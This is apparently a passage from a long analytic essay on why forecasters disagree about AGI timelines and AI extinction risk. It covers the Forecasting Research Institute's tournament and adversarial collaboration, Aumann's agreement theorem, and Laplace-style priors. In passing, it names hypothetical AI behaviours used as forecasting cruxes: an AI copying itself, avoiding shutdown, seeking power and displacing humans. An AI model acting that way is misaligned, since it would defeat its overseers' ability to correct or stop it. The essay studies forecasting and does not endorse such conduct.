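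Economists' different expectations within the same scenario accounted for 16.1% of total variance in their forecasts of GDP growth in 2030. Disagreement about AI progress accounted for 0.3%, and the economists' own uncertainty accounted for the rest. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy. This contradicts Cunningham's earlier argument that the main disagreement was about how capable AI would become.

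The economists disagreed about AI despite the 0.3% figure. The middle half of them put the probability of slow progress anywhere from about 17% to 60%. This disagreement hardly affected the growth forecasts because they didn't expect AI progress to change growth much by 2030. The median forecast was 2.0% a year with slow progress and 3.3% with rapid progress.

The calculation also combined the slow and moderate scenarios, so disagreement about which of those would happen counted as disagreement about economics. That probably doesn't reverse the result, because the median growth forecasts for the two were only 0.6 points apart. Another limitation, which the paper acknowledges, is that two people who both assume "rapid" progress may be imagining AI with different abilities.

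The results for 2050 are harder to interpret. For labor force participation (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one), different expectations within a scenario accounted for 39.7% of the variance, and disagreement about AI progress accounted for only 0.2%. But the scenarios only describe AI in 2030. Two economists could agree about 2030 and expect very different AI by 2050, and that difference would be classified as economic disagreement. The result is therefore hard to apply to AGI timelines, because many of the disputed dates fall between 2030 and 2050.

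## What happened when forecasters exchanged arguments

In two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute, people who disagreed about AI debated it for weeks or months, and their forecasts barely converged. Most of the forecasts compared so far come from people who answered separately, so we can't tell from them whether discussion would bring the dates closer together.

Both studies measured AI risk, the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. Timelines affect this risk, because powerful AI can't cause extinction by 2100 unless it exists before then, but so do the goals such systems would have and how well people would respond. Two forecasters can agree on timelines and still disagree widely about risk, so these results are only indirect evidence about timelines.

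### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the institute ran the four-stage Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. About 30 of the experts specialized in AI. Participants earned rewards for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so for long-range questions the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say.

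After four months of discussion in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. These are odds of about 1 to 32 and 1 to 262, so a superforecaster would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 8 to reach the experts' view, and the discussion supplied nothing close to that. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other, and they suspect that participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their existing views. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally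 accurate overall on 38 short-run questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

Timelines probably explain only part of the gap. When the superforecasters assumed that AGI, or AI with a comparable effect on the economy, would exist by 2070, their forecasts of extinction more than quadrupled. Quadrupling 0.38% gives about 1.5%, which is only half the figure the experts gave without that assumption.

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander writes that one might have expected the experts and superforecasters to converge on good answers, since the experts knew the subject and the superforecasters knew how to make predictions. He suggests they didn't because many participants had never really encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, may not have been long enough to absorb them.

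### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

The institute's second study partly answers Alexander. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. All the concerned participants were domain experts, whom the institute found through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

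For eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Each side tried to identify cruxes, questions that would be answered by about 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100. Existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population or the world economy tiny for at least a million years.

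The median sceptic began at 0.10% and ended at 0.12%. The median concerned participant began at 25% and ended at 20%.

The gap between the medians fell from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, or by a fifth. The sceptics' median odds went from 1:999 to about 1:832, and the concerned participants' from 1:3 to 1:4. Bringing a typical sceptic to the typical concerned view would have taken evidence with a likelihood ratio of 333 at the start and 208 at the end. On a logarithmic scale, on which independent pieces of evidence add up, the gap shrank by only about 8%.

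Some of that came from outside the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. They would presumably have noticed this without the project.

### Whether the two sides understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the lasting disagreement. One, Alexander's, was that people hadn't engaged for long enough or had misunderstood the other side. They found moderate evidence against it, because participants had spent 25 to 100 hours each and could summarize the opposing arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys.

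The sceptics' summary of the concerned group's case left out an important point. When the Forecasting Research Institute posted its findings online, one reader noticed that the concerned group's own summary began with the claim that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. Someone who believes this will start from a much higher estimate of risk than someone who thinks disaster requires many things to go wrong.

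The finding may also apply only to people who have done this much reading. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to share some sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Ignorance of the arguments could therefore explain some of the disagreement among AI researchers in general, even though it explains little of it among these 22 people.

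### Questions that could change minds by 2030

Different expectations about the next few years seemed to explain little of the disagreement between the two sides, so waiting to see who was right would probably not settle it. The best question they found for bringing them together was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, reducing it on average from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 for the median pairing of a sceptic with a concerned participant.

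Part of the reason is arithmetic. Before someone learns the answer to a yes-or-no question, their probability is the average of what it would be after a yes and after a no, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. Suppose a concerned forecaster at 25% and a sceptic at 1% both think yes and no are equally likely. A yes would move them to 35% and 1.8%, and a no would move them to 15% and 0.2%. The gap between them, now 24 points, would become either 33.2 or 14.8 points, which average 24. If two people agree about how likely each answer is, they can't expect the answer to bring them closer on average, however much each would learn from it.

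Individual participants could still learn a good deal. At least half of each group had a question that was 5 to 10% as informative as an oracle announcing whether the catastrophe would happen. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25%. An event she considers 20% likely would lower her estimate to 6.2% if it happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't.

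But the two groups mostly disagreed about which questions mattered most. The concerned participants would learn most from results in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. They generally distrusted theoretical arguments, but said they would change their minds if power-seeking appeared in real systems.

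Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities are constantly debated, but they were weak cruxes for the disagreement about extinction risk. A similar exercise about timelines might well find better cruxes. Someone certain that AGI would be harmless, for example, could learn a lot about its arrival date from a new capability without changing their estimate of the risk.

### Agreement on powerful AI, 405 years apart on its consequences

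The two sides agreed more about the long run. The median sceptic put the chance of "powerful AI" existing by 2100 at 90%, and the median concerned participant put it at 88%. The term meant AI that outperforms people at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains.

The two groups disagreed about what would follow. Participants estimated when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics argued that AI would need strong physical abilities as well as cognitive ones to do severe damage, and that a "long tail" of tasks would still require people.

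The two sides may still have had different AGI timelines. One person could have a median of 2035 and another of 2075, and both could give a 90% chance by 2100. But their agreement about 2100 suggests that the sceptics' low estimates of risk didn't depend on AGI being centuries away. The sceptics expected a long interval between AI that can do most cognitive work and AI that runs the world. Rosenberg and colleagues list the time until AI far exceeds humans in every relevant domain among the main sources of disagreement. The institute didn't establish when the sceptics expected superintelligence, and it says this needs more research.

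The groups' forecasts were also closer when the question covered a wider range of harms over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or a collapse in well-being. The median was 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Both the period and the list of harms had changed, so it's hard to know which change narrowed the gap.

The remaining explanation was a difference in worldview. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned participants noted that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones. The concerned participants also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. A reader of the institute's post replied that this might not reflect temperament, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point out that it has never happened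 before.

### How much weight the two studies can bear

The collaboration had only 11 people on each side, so the median is one person's answer, and a few changes of mind can move it. The institute also chose people because they disagreed strongly, which could have biased the result in either direction. People selected for extreme answers often give less extreme ones the next time, so some narrowing might have appeared even without persuasion. But people with extreme views may also be unusually stubborn, and the study left out those in the middle.

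Both studies are also old. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the collaboration took place within weeks of GPT-4's release. They show that exchanging arguments in 2022 and 2023 didn't produce agreement, but people now have much more evidence to discuss.

Still, the result is in line with findings from other fields. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such projects whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% gave more complicated answers, for example that each theory had evolved a bit. At least some of these scholars had run new studies together to test their theories, but forecasters can't yet test predictions about the year 2100 that way.

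### Moving in the same direction

Forecasters can all change their estimates in the same direction without agreeing any more than before. If two people each move their AGI dates five years earlier, both have responded to something, but their dates are still as far apart as they were.

In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel estimated AI's impact by 2040 on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their first forecast. One point is the difference between credit cards and electricity, so a forecaster in that group could still have changed their estimate substantially.

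The average forecast rose in every group, including a sample of the general public:

| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17. Over the same nine months, the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81, and the gap between superforecasters and the public doubled from 0.32 to 0.64. All three groups raised their forecasts, but the public raised its forecasts the least.

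The convergence between experts and superforecasters is in their average forecasts, and the members of each group may still disagree as much as before. Across the panel, 15% of forecasters moved up by more than a point and 11% moved down by more than a point, so a sizable minority went against the trend. There is some evidence that experts came to agree more with each other, since the share who thought level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. But the panel is a survey rather than a debate, and nine months of AI progress are a more likely cause of these changes than arguments between forecasters.

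It is harder to say whether superforecasters' AGI timelines have shortened since the tournament. In 2022 they gave "advanced AI" a 50% chance of existing by 2060. But in a survey at the end of the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance by 2070 to AGI that could cheaply and fully replace human labor or transform the economy as much. Their 2026 answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2047. That is a small change from the first forecast but a large one from the second, and the definitions differ too much to tell which comparison is fairer.

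### People who were new to the arguments

Arguments do change some people's minds. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued at Harvard for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

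Attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average estimate, based on the middle of each range, rose by 6 percentage points, but the change depended on how much people had already heard about the subject:

| Earlier familiarity | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
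| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Before the event, people's estimates had no significant relationship to their familiarity with the arguments. After an hour of the same discussion, less familiar people gave higher estimates than more familiar people.

The study has obvious weaknesses. Soares co-wrote the study and gave the talk himself, and the audience had chosen to come. The audience's median estimate was already around 50% before he spoke, against 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Some people may have raised their answers because they felt expected to. The "experts" were self-described, and only two of the ten changed their answers.

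The pattern is nevertheless what we would expect from Bayes' rule. An argument may have a likelihood ratio well above 1 for a newcomer, but most of the experienced attendees had presumably already taken it into account, much as Mowshowitz had made his large changes before METR's report on Anthropic came out.

Earlier familiarity with the arguments doesn't explain the tournament's result so easily. If Alexander is right, many of the superforecasters were also new to these arguments, and they had four months to consider them instead of an hour. Unlike the Harvard audience, they were competing for accuracy and heard both sides at length. They may also have arrived with firm views about how quickly the world changes, even if they had never thought much about AI.

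## Aumann's theorem: when rational people cannot agree to disagree

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that, under certain conditions, rational people can't knowingly keep different probabilities for the same event. AGI forecasters routinely do this, so at least one of his conditions must fail for them.

### What Aumann proved

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. They don't need to have the same evidence, or even know each other's evidence.

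One of Aumann's examples shows why this is possible. Two people consider every possible bias of a coin equally likely, and each secretly tosses it once. One gets heads and gives heads a 2/3 chance on the next toss. The other gets tails and gives heads a 1/3 chance. Once they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. Working this out is harder if neither knows how many times the other has tossed the coin. Someone who got three heads and a tail would also say 2/3, so the figure no longer shows how much evidence the person has. AGI forecasters have this problem, because a date of 2032 could come from years of study or from one persuasive chart.

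To state the theorem precisely, Aumann starts with a list of all possible states of the world. Each person has an information partition, which divides the states into sets that don't overlap. The person learns which set contains the true state, but can't tell apart the states within that set. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives a simple case in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (2015). A stranger is equally likely to be an old man, an old woman, a young man or a young woman. Alice learns the stranger's sex and Bob learns the stranger's age. If the stranger is an old woman, Alice is certain the stranger is a woman, while Bob thinks the probability is 50%.

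A fact is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. We can check this using partitions. To build what we'll call the common set, we start with the true state and add every state that Alice can't rule out. We then add every state that Bob couldn't rule out if any of those were true, do the same for Alice again, and continue until there is nothing left to add. A fact is common knowledge if it is true in every state in this set. In the case of the stranger, the set contains all four people. Alice's probability that the stranger is a woman is 100% in two of those states and 0% in the other two, so her probability isn't common knowledge, and the theorem doesn't require her to agree with Bob.

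The proof is short. The common set is made up of whole sets from Alice's partition. If her posterior is common knowledge, it must be the same in each of them, say 30%. An event with a 30% probability in every part of the common set has a 30% probability in the common set as a whole. Bob's posterior must equal the event's probability in the common set too, for the same reason. They share a prior, so they calculate the same probability for that set:

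Alice's posterior = P(event | common set) = Bob's posterior

### A conversation with nine possible states

Suppose there are nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9, and an event happens only in states 3 and 4. Alice's partition is {1,2,3}, {4,5,6}, {7,8,9}. Bob's is {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8}, {9}. Each knows the other's partition, but not which set the other has observed.

The true state is 1. Alice knows only that the state is 1, 2 or 3, so she gives the event a probability of 1/3. Bob knows that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so he gives it 1/2. They take turns announcing their probabilities, and each announcement publicly rules out the states in which the speaker would have given a different figure.

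| Announcement | Probability | States it rules out | States left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's first | 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, where she would have said 0 | 1 to 6 |
| Bob's first | 1/2 | 5 and 6, where he would have said 0 | 1 to 4 |
| Alice's second | 1/3 | 4, where she would have said 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Bob's second | 1/3 | None | 1 to 3 |

Alice's second announcement changes Bob's mind, even though she only repeats her estimate of 1/3. If the state had been 4, she would have started with 4, 5 and 6 as the possible states. Bob's answer of 1/2 would have ruled out 5 and 6, and she would then have been certain of the event. Since she still says 1/3, Bob rules out state 4 and moves to 1/3 as well.

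Each of them could have predicted the other's first answer. Alice knew Bob's set had to be {1,2,3,4}, so he would say 1/2. Bob knew her set was either {1,2,3} or {4,5,6}, and she would say 1/3 in both cases. They disagreed anyway, because their probabilities weren't yet common knowledge. As far as Bob knew, the state might be 4, in which case Alice would have thought he might say 0. Aumann makes the same point with a four-state example. To reach agreement, forecasters therefore have to learn from each other's responses as well as from each other's published forecasts.

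### What agreement does not guarantee

The theorem doesn't show that rational discussion leads to the truth, though people sometimes take it to. Alice and Bob use their evidence correctly, yet they agree on 1/3 for an event that doesn't happen. Two people who share a badly mistaken prior could agree just as completely on a much worse answer. If every AGI forecaster settled on 2035, that alone wouldn't show that 2035 was a good forecast.

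People can also agree on a different answer from the one they would reach by pooling all their evidence. A LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* gives an example in which Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in private. Whatever they roll, each assigns a 1/6 probability to the two results matching. Their probabilities are equal and common knowledge, so neither would learn anything from exchanging them again. If they told each other what they had rolled, they would know whether the results matched.

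Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that ideal reasoners rarely agree on a probability while useful evidence remains unshared. If the dice are slightly unfair, for instance, Alice's exact probability shows which number she rolled. But this depends on exact figures, and AGI forecasters usually round theirs to something like 20%, so they are more likely than ideal reasoners to agree on a figure without sharing all their useful evidence.

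People who already agree can also learn from each other. In another of the review's examples, a coin is equally likely to favor heads or tails, and it lands on its favored side 90% of the time. Someone tosses it twice. Two people each see one toss, possibly the same one, and neither knows which toss the other saw. If both see heads, each thinks there is a 90% chance that the coin favors heads. When they learn that they agree, both should move to about 94%, because they may have seen different tosses.

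### How long agreement takes

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also proved that if there are finitely many states, two people with a common prior will always agree after enough announcements. Each announcement that teaches someone something splits one of the sets in their partition, which can happen only finitely many times. But Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed how to construct cases in which both people repeat the same conflicting figures for any number of steps, then suddenly agree.

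*The Complexity of Agreement* shows that two people need at most about 1/(δε²) messages, up to a constant factor, to have at least a 1 − δ chance of agreeing to within ε. For a 90% chance of agreeing to within 10 percentage points (δ = ε = 0.1), that is about 1,000 messages. The number doesn't depend on how much the two people know, and each message can be as short as two bits. The result refuted Aaronson's own suspicion that honest, rational people might disagree because they don't have time to finish the conversation.

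Aaronson (2004) gives a short proof in *The Communication Cost of Agreement*, using an onlooker who shares Alice and Bob's prior and hears every message but has no other evidence. While Alice and Bob have at least a δ chance of being more than ε apart, each new message moves the onlooker's probability in a direction she couldn't have predicted. On average, each move increases the square of her probability by at least δε². The square of a probability can't exceed 1, so this can't happen more than 1/(δε²) times. Aaronson adds that ordinary questions usually take far fewer steps.

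The calculations are a bigger obstacle than the messages. Ideal reasoners would have to consider every possible state of the world, so Aaronson devised a procedure that imitates them by sampling states and adding random noise to the messages. Its running time doesn't depend on how much the reasoners know either, but it grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is a billion when δ and ε are both 0.1. Aaronson called the procedure "still not practical" but expected that others could improve it.

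Human forecasters can't do anything like this in their heads. The LessWrong review points out that someone who hears a friend's revised probability often won't know what to infer from it, and recommends sharing the observations and analysis instead. AGI forecasters already do that, since their debates consist mostly of arguments and data, but they still disagree.

### Predicting which way the other person will disagree

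Aumann's theorem applies at the end of a conversation, when everyone is sure that nobody will change their mind again. In *We Can't Foresee to Disagree*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that real conversations often get that far. In *Disagreement is unpredictable* (2002), he proved a related result that applies at any point in a conversation, even if people are still receiving new private evidence. If two rational people have a common prior, neither can publicly predict whether the other's next estimate will be higher or lower than their own.

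Aaronson illustrates how strange this is. Bob gives a 5% chance that someone will build useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice tells him her estimate is 90%. If they are rational and share a prior, she should expect him to move to 90% on average, though he may say 85% or 95% depending on what else he knows. Her estimate already reflects her evidence, and if she could foresee that his evidence would bring the answer below 90%, she should already have lowered it. Most people in her place would expect Bob to move only to 10 or 15%, partly out of politeness.

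This is strictly true only of public predictions, as the nine-state example shows. After her first announcement, Alice privately knows that Bob will say 1/2, which is higher than her 1/3. An onlooker knows only that the state is between 1 and 6. Bob would say 1/2 in four of those states and 0 in the other two, which averages to 1/3. If Alice announced that Bob's answer would be higher than hers, he could infer that her set was {1,2,3} rather than {4,5,6}. He would then say 1/3, and her prediction would be wrong.

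Anyone who follows AGI forecasting can make such predictions publicly and be right. When Kokotajlo gives his probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029, he, Erdil and their listeners all know that Erdil's will be lower. The same was true of superforecasters and AI experts throughout the 2022 tournament on extinction risk.

A single exchange can't prove that anyone is irrational. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in *Rational Dialogues* (2023) that any finite series of probabilities could open a rational conversation, provided nobody claims certainty and is then contradicted. In one of their examples, one person keeps saying 3/4 and the other keeps saying 1/4 until they suddenly agree on 3/4.

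But such a conversation is very unlikely to last. Suppose two rational people with a common prior keep answering 50% and 20%, roughly Kokotajlo's and Erdil's answers. After hearing 50%, an onlooker with the same prior should expect the reply to average 50%. Since no reply can exceed 100%, the chance of a reply of 20% or less is at most 62.5% (0.625 × 20% + 0.375 × 100% = 50%). After hearing 20%, the onlooker should expect the next figure to average 20%, so the chance that it is 50% or more is at most 40%. The chance that both people repeat their figures for a full round is therefore at most 0.625 × 0.4, or 25%, and the chance for five rounds is below one in a thousand.

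### Which condition fails

The theorem has five main conditions, and each could fail in a recognizable way.

| Condition | How it could fail among AGI forecasters |
|---|---|
| They are forecasting the same event | One means automated AI research, and the other means AI that can do every job |
| They have a common prior | They would give different dates even if they had exactly the same evidence |
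| They update by Bayes' rule | One explains away slow progress, or the other explains away fast progress |
| They report honestly | A chief executive gives an early date to attract investors, or an academic gives a late one to seem sensible |
| Their posteriors are common knowledge | They have read each other's old forecasts, but don't know each other's current ones |

When Kokotajlo and Erdil answered Patel's question, they were forecasting the same event. Each also heard the other's answer, so their probabilities were probably close to common knowledge. Honesty is harder to check, and a forecaster can fail this condition without lying, for example by publishing the figure he held before partly deferring to other experts. But forecasters on both sides have defended their figures in detail for years, and few accuse one another of not believing what they say.

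Small failures of these conditions shouldn't cause large disagreements. *Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) reviews results that relax Aumann's assumptions. For example, if two people are nearly certain that they have understood each other and that both are honest, their estimates must be nearly equal. Similar results hold for some people who aren't perfect Bayesians. Limited computing power may not justify much disagreement either. According to *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (2003), if two people want to be Bayesians but can't do all the calculations, and their estimates pass some simple consistency checks, they can agree to disagree only if they also disagree about their average error. That is a disagreement about how reliable they are, and more information about the world wouldn't resolve it.

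This leaves biased updating and different priors, which are hard to tell apart without knowing what each forecaster expected before the evidence came in. In Aumann's framework, a prior covers every possible state of the world, including every result a METR test might produce. Two people who both initially gave AGI by 2035 a 20% chance therefore still have different priors if they disagree about how likely a benchmark score would be if AGI were near.

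Suspicion of bias can also keep two people disagreeing, even if neither is biased. Aumann acknowledged that people who respect each other may still suspect each other of systematic errors, such as ignoring unpleasant information. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman points out that Aumann's proof requires it to be common knowledge that both people share a particular prior and that both update on it correctly. Aumann left both requirements out of his statement of the theorem. Kokotajlo and Erdil could therefore have the same prior and update perfectly, and still disagree because each had doubts about the other. Whether those doubts would be justified depends on how much more each man should trust himself than an equal.

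### Whether rational people must share a prior

Cowen and Hanson think the common prior is the only condition that makes a big difference. The case for it goes back to the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann noticed that his theorem could count against this view, since people who respect each other do disagree, but he thought their biases might explain the disagreement.

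Aaronson asks people who claim to have different priors what caused the difference. If the answer is a career or a teacher, the two people must have had the same prior before that influence began. Their different experiences since then are evidence, which they can share with each other. An AGI forecaster who says that years of studying economic history made her expect slow change isn't describing her prior in this sense. If we trace the causes back far enough, only differences present at conception remain, and people have opinions on far more topics than DNA could encode.

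DNA could, however, encode a tendency to think that one reasons better than other people. Cowen and Hanson argue that this tendency, combined with random influences such as mood or how someone first heard about a topic, explains most disagreements. They call these disagreements dishonest because people think this way while readily criticizing others for having too high an opinion of themselves. By "dishonest" they mean violating a standard one applies to others, not lying. Their claim is tentative and concerns disagreements in general, and they offer no evidence about forecasters in particular.

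Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, supplies a more formal argument. He asks people to consider how they came to have their priors, and calls their beliefs about this process a pre-prior. His main assumption is that a rational person's prior should be what the pre-prior implies once the person learns who received which prior. If I received prior *P* and you received *P*′, this gives:

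pre-prior(event | I have *P*, you have *P*′) = *P*(event)

If we had received each other's priors, it would give:

pre-prior(event | I have *P*′, you have *P*) = *P*′(event)

Suppose I think swapping our priors would not have changed how likely the event was. Then the left-hand sides are equal, so *P*(event) and *P*′(event) are equal too.

In Hanson's example, two astronomers have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Each has to believe that he would have been inclined towards a finite universe only if a finite universe were more likely, and that the other's inclinations don't track the truth this way. The same applies to two AGI forecasters, one born with a taste for dramatic change and the other cautious. To keep her prior, the first would have to believe that she would probably have been born more cautious if AGI had been further away, which nothing known about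 genetics supports.

The argument depends on Hanson's assumption about pre-priors, which a critic can reject. Every chain of reasons has to stop somewhere, and someone who gave up every belief with an accidental origin might have none left. Pre-priors are also hypothetical, since nobody has ever actually held them.

Other economists reject the demand for a common prior altogether. Morris (1995) asks why economists let each person have their own preferences but not their own probabilities, when the standard theory derives both separately for each person. Hanson notes that neither Morris nor Faruk Gul, who debated the question with Aumann in 1998, finds the argument for common priors compelling. In the most permissive view, a prior is just part of describing how someone behaves, and no prior is more rational than another. Cowen and Hanson reply that almost any belief would then be rational.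 For example, a forecaster who gave AGI a 99% chance of arriving next Tuesday would count as rational as long as she had updated correctly.

Many people prefer a position between these extremes, in which some priors are unreasonable but reasonable ones can still differ. That would allow Kokotajlo and Erdil to disagree without either having made a mistake. But Aaronson argues that if priors were the whole explanation, people would say they reject each other's starting points but agree on what would follow from them. He rarely sees this outside mathematics. The sceptics and concerned participants in the 2023 collaboration partly did this, since they could summarize each other's arguments well. But people can summarize an argument without accepting that its conclusion follows from its premises.

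Small differences between priors may not matter much. In 2013 Ziv Hellman proved that if two people's priors are nearly the same, by a measure he defined, and their posteriors are common knowledge, then their posteriors are nearly the same too. But a difference of a few percentage points can still be large. Suppose one person gives an early intelligence explosion a 1% chance and another gives it 0.1%, so their odds differ by a factor of about ten. If both then see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 in its favor, the first moves to about 50% and the second to about 9%.

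## Reference classes, base rates and trends

AGI forecasters usually defend their priors by pointing to a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases. To estimate how long a team will take to design a school curriculum, for example, we can look up how long other teams took. Forecasters call the set of similar cases a reference class. The reference class problem is that every event belongs to many reference classes, which can have very different base rates. The problem is severe for AGI because nobody has built it and people disagree about what it most resembles.

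### What AGI resembles

A sceptic may compare today's forecasts with earlier predictions of human-level AI. People have made such predictions since the 1950s, and every one whose date has passed was wrong. This record is a good reason to distrust a confident date, but it is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, because those predictions would have failed whether AGI is two years away or a hundred.

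Some people treat AGI as a hard research goal, like powered flight, or as a technology as important as electricity, of the kind that appears perhaps once a century. Those who see it as the next stage in the growth of computing expect steady exponential progress. Others compare it with the arrival of humans, who came to dominate other species largely through intelligence. Only one species has done this, so we can't estimate a frequency from it.

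Many forecasters don't commit to one comparison. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in 2026 about AI's impact by 2040, experts gave, on average, a 35% chance that it would match electricity, 24% agriculture and 11% the rise of humans. Superforecasters gave almost the same figures.

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people who disagree about whether AGI will transform society mostly disagree about how technology has changed in the past, and much less about technical questions. If so, learning more about language models won't bring their views closer. But Fisher and Severini base this on the arguments people make in public, so we can't tell from their work how much these views of history affect anyone's timeline estimates.

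### Seventy years without AGI

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to work out what someone should believe before looking at how AI works. He imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956, when the field began. Each year she learns how much effort has gone into AI research and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

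He starts from a rule that the mathematician Laplace devised for someone who knows only that the sun has risen every day so far. Laplace treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and at the outset considered every possible value of that chance equally likely. After *N* sunrises, the chance of another is (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). We get the same answer by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then taking the fraction of successes.

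For AGI, each year of research is a trial, and every trial so far has failed. Davidson lets the number of imaginary failures vary. With one imaginary success and *b* imaginary failures, the chance of success in the first year is 1/(1 + *b*). After *n* real failures, the chance that the next year also fails is (*b* + *n*)/(*b* + *n* + 1), the chance for the year after that is (*b* + *n* + 1)/(*b* + *n* + 2), and so on. If we multiply *m* of these fractions together, nearly everything cancels and leaves (*b* + *n*)/(*b* + *n* + *m*). The chance of success within *m* more years is therefore:

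*m* / (*b* + *n* + *m*)

By the end of 2026, AI researchers will have been trying to build AGI for 70 years, counting from 1956. Laplace's rule has *b* = 1, so the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/81, or 12%. If we instead count from 2012, when neural networks began to beat other methods at recognizing images, there are only 14 years of failure and the chance is 10/25, or 40%. If we count from 1956 but think the first year had only a 1 in 300 chance, *b* is 299 and the chance is 10/379, or 2.6%.

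| Start of the count | First-year chance | AGI within ten years of 2026 | Year the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1/2 | 40% | 2041 |
| 1956 | 1/2 | 12% | 2097 |
| 1956 | 1/300 | 2.6% | 2395 |

All three forecasts use the same evidence, that AGI doesn't exist yet. The odds in the top row are about 25 times those in the bottom row, and two people who started from these rows and agreed on every later likelihood ratio would still have odds that differ by that factor.

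However, the rows aren't equally credible. Davidson points out that Laplace's rule gives AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten, which nobody should have believed about such an ambitious project. The results also depend on the length of each trial. With trials of one month instead of one year, the chance for the first ten years rises to 99%.

The 40% figure has the same fault. Someone who applied Laplace's rule in 2012 would have given AGI a 93% chance of existing by now. Suppose she had instead divided her confidence equally between that rule and one with a first-year chance of 1/300. The probability of no AGI by now was about 7% under Laplace's rule and 96% under the other, so she should now have only about 7% confidence in Laplace's rule. Her combined chance of AGI in the next ten years would be about 5.5%. A short-timeline forecaster therefore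 needs evidence beyond the number of years without AGI.

### Where the first-year chance comes from

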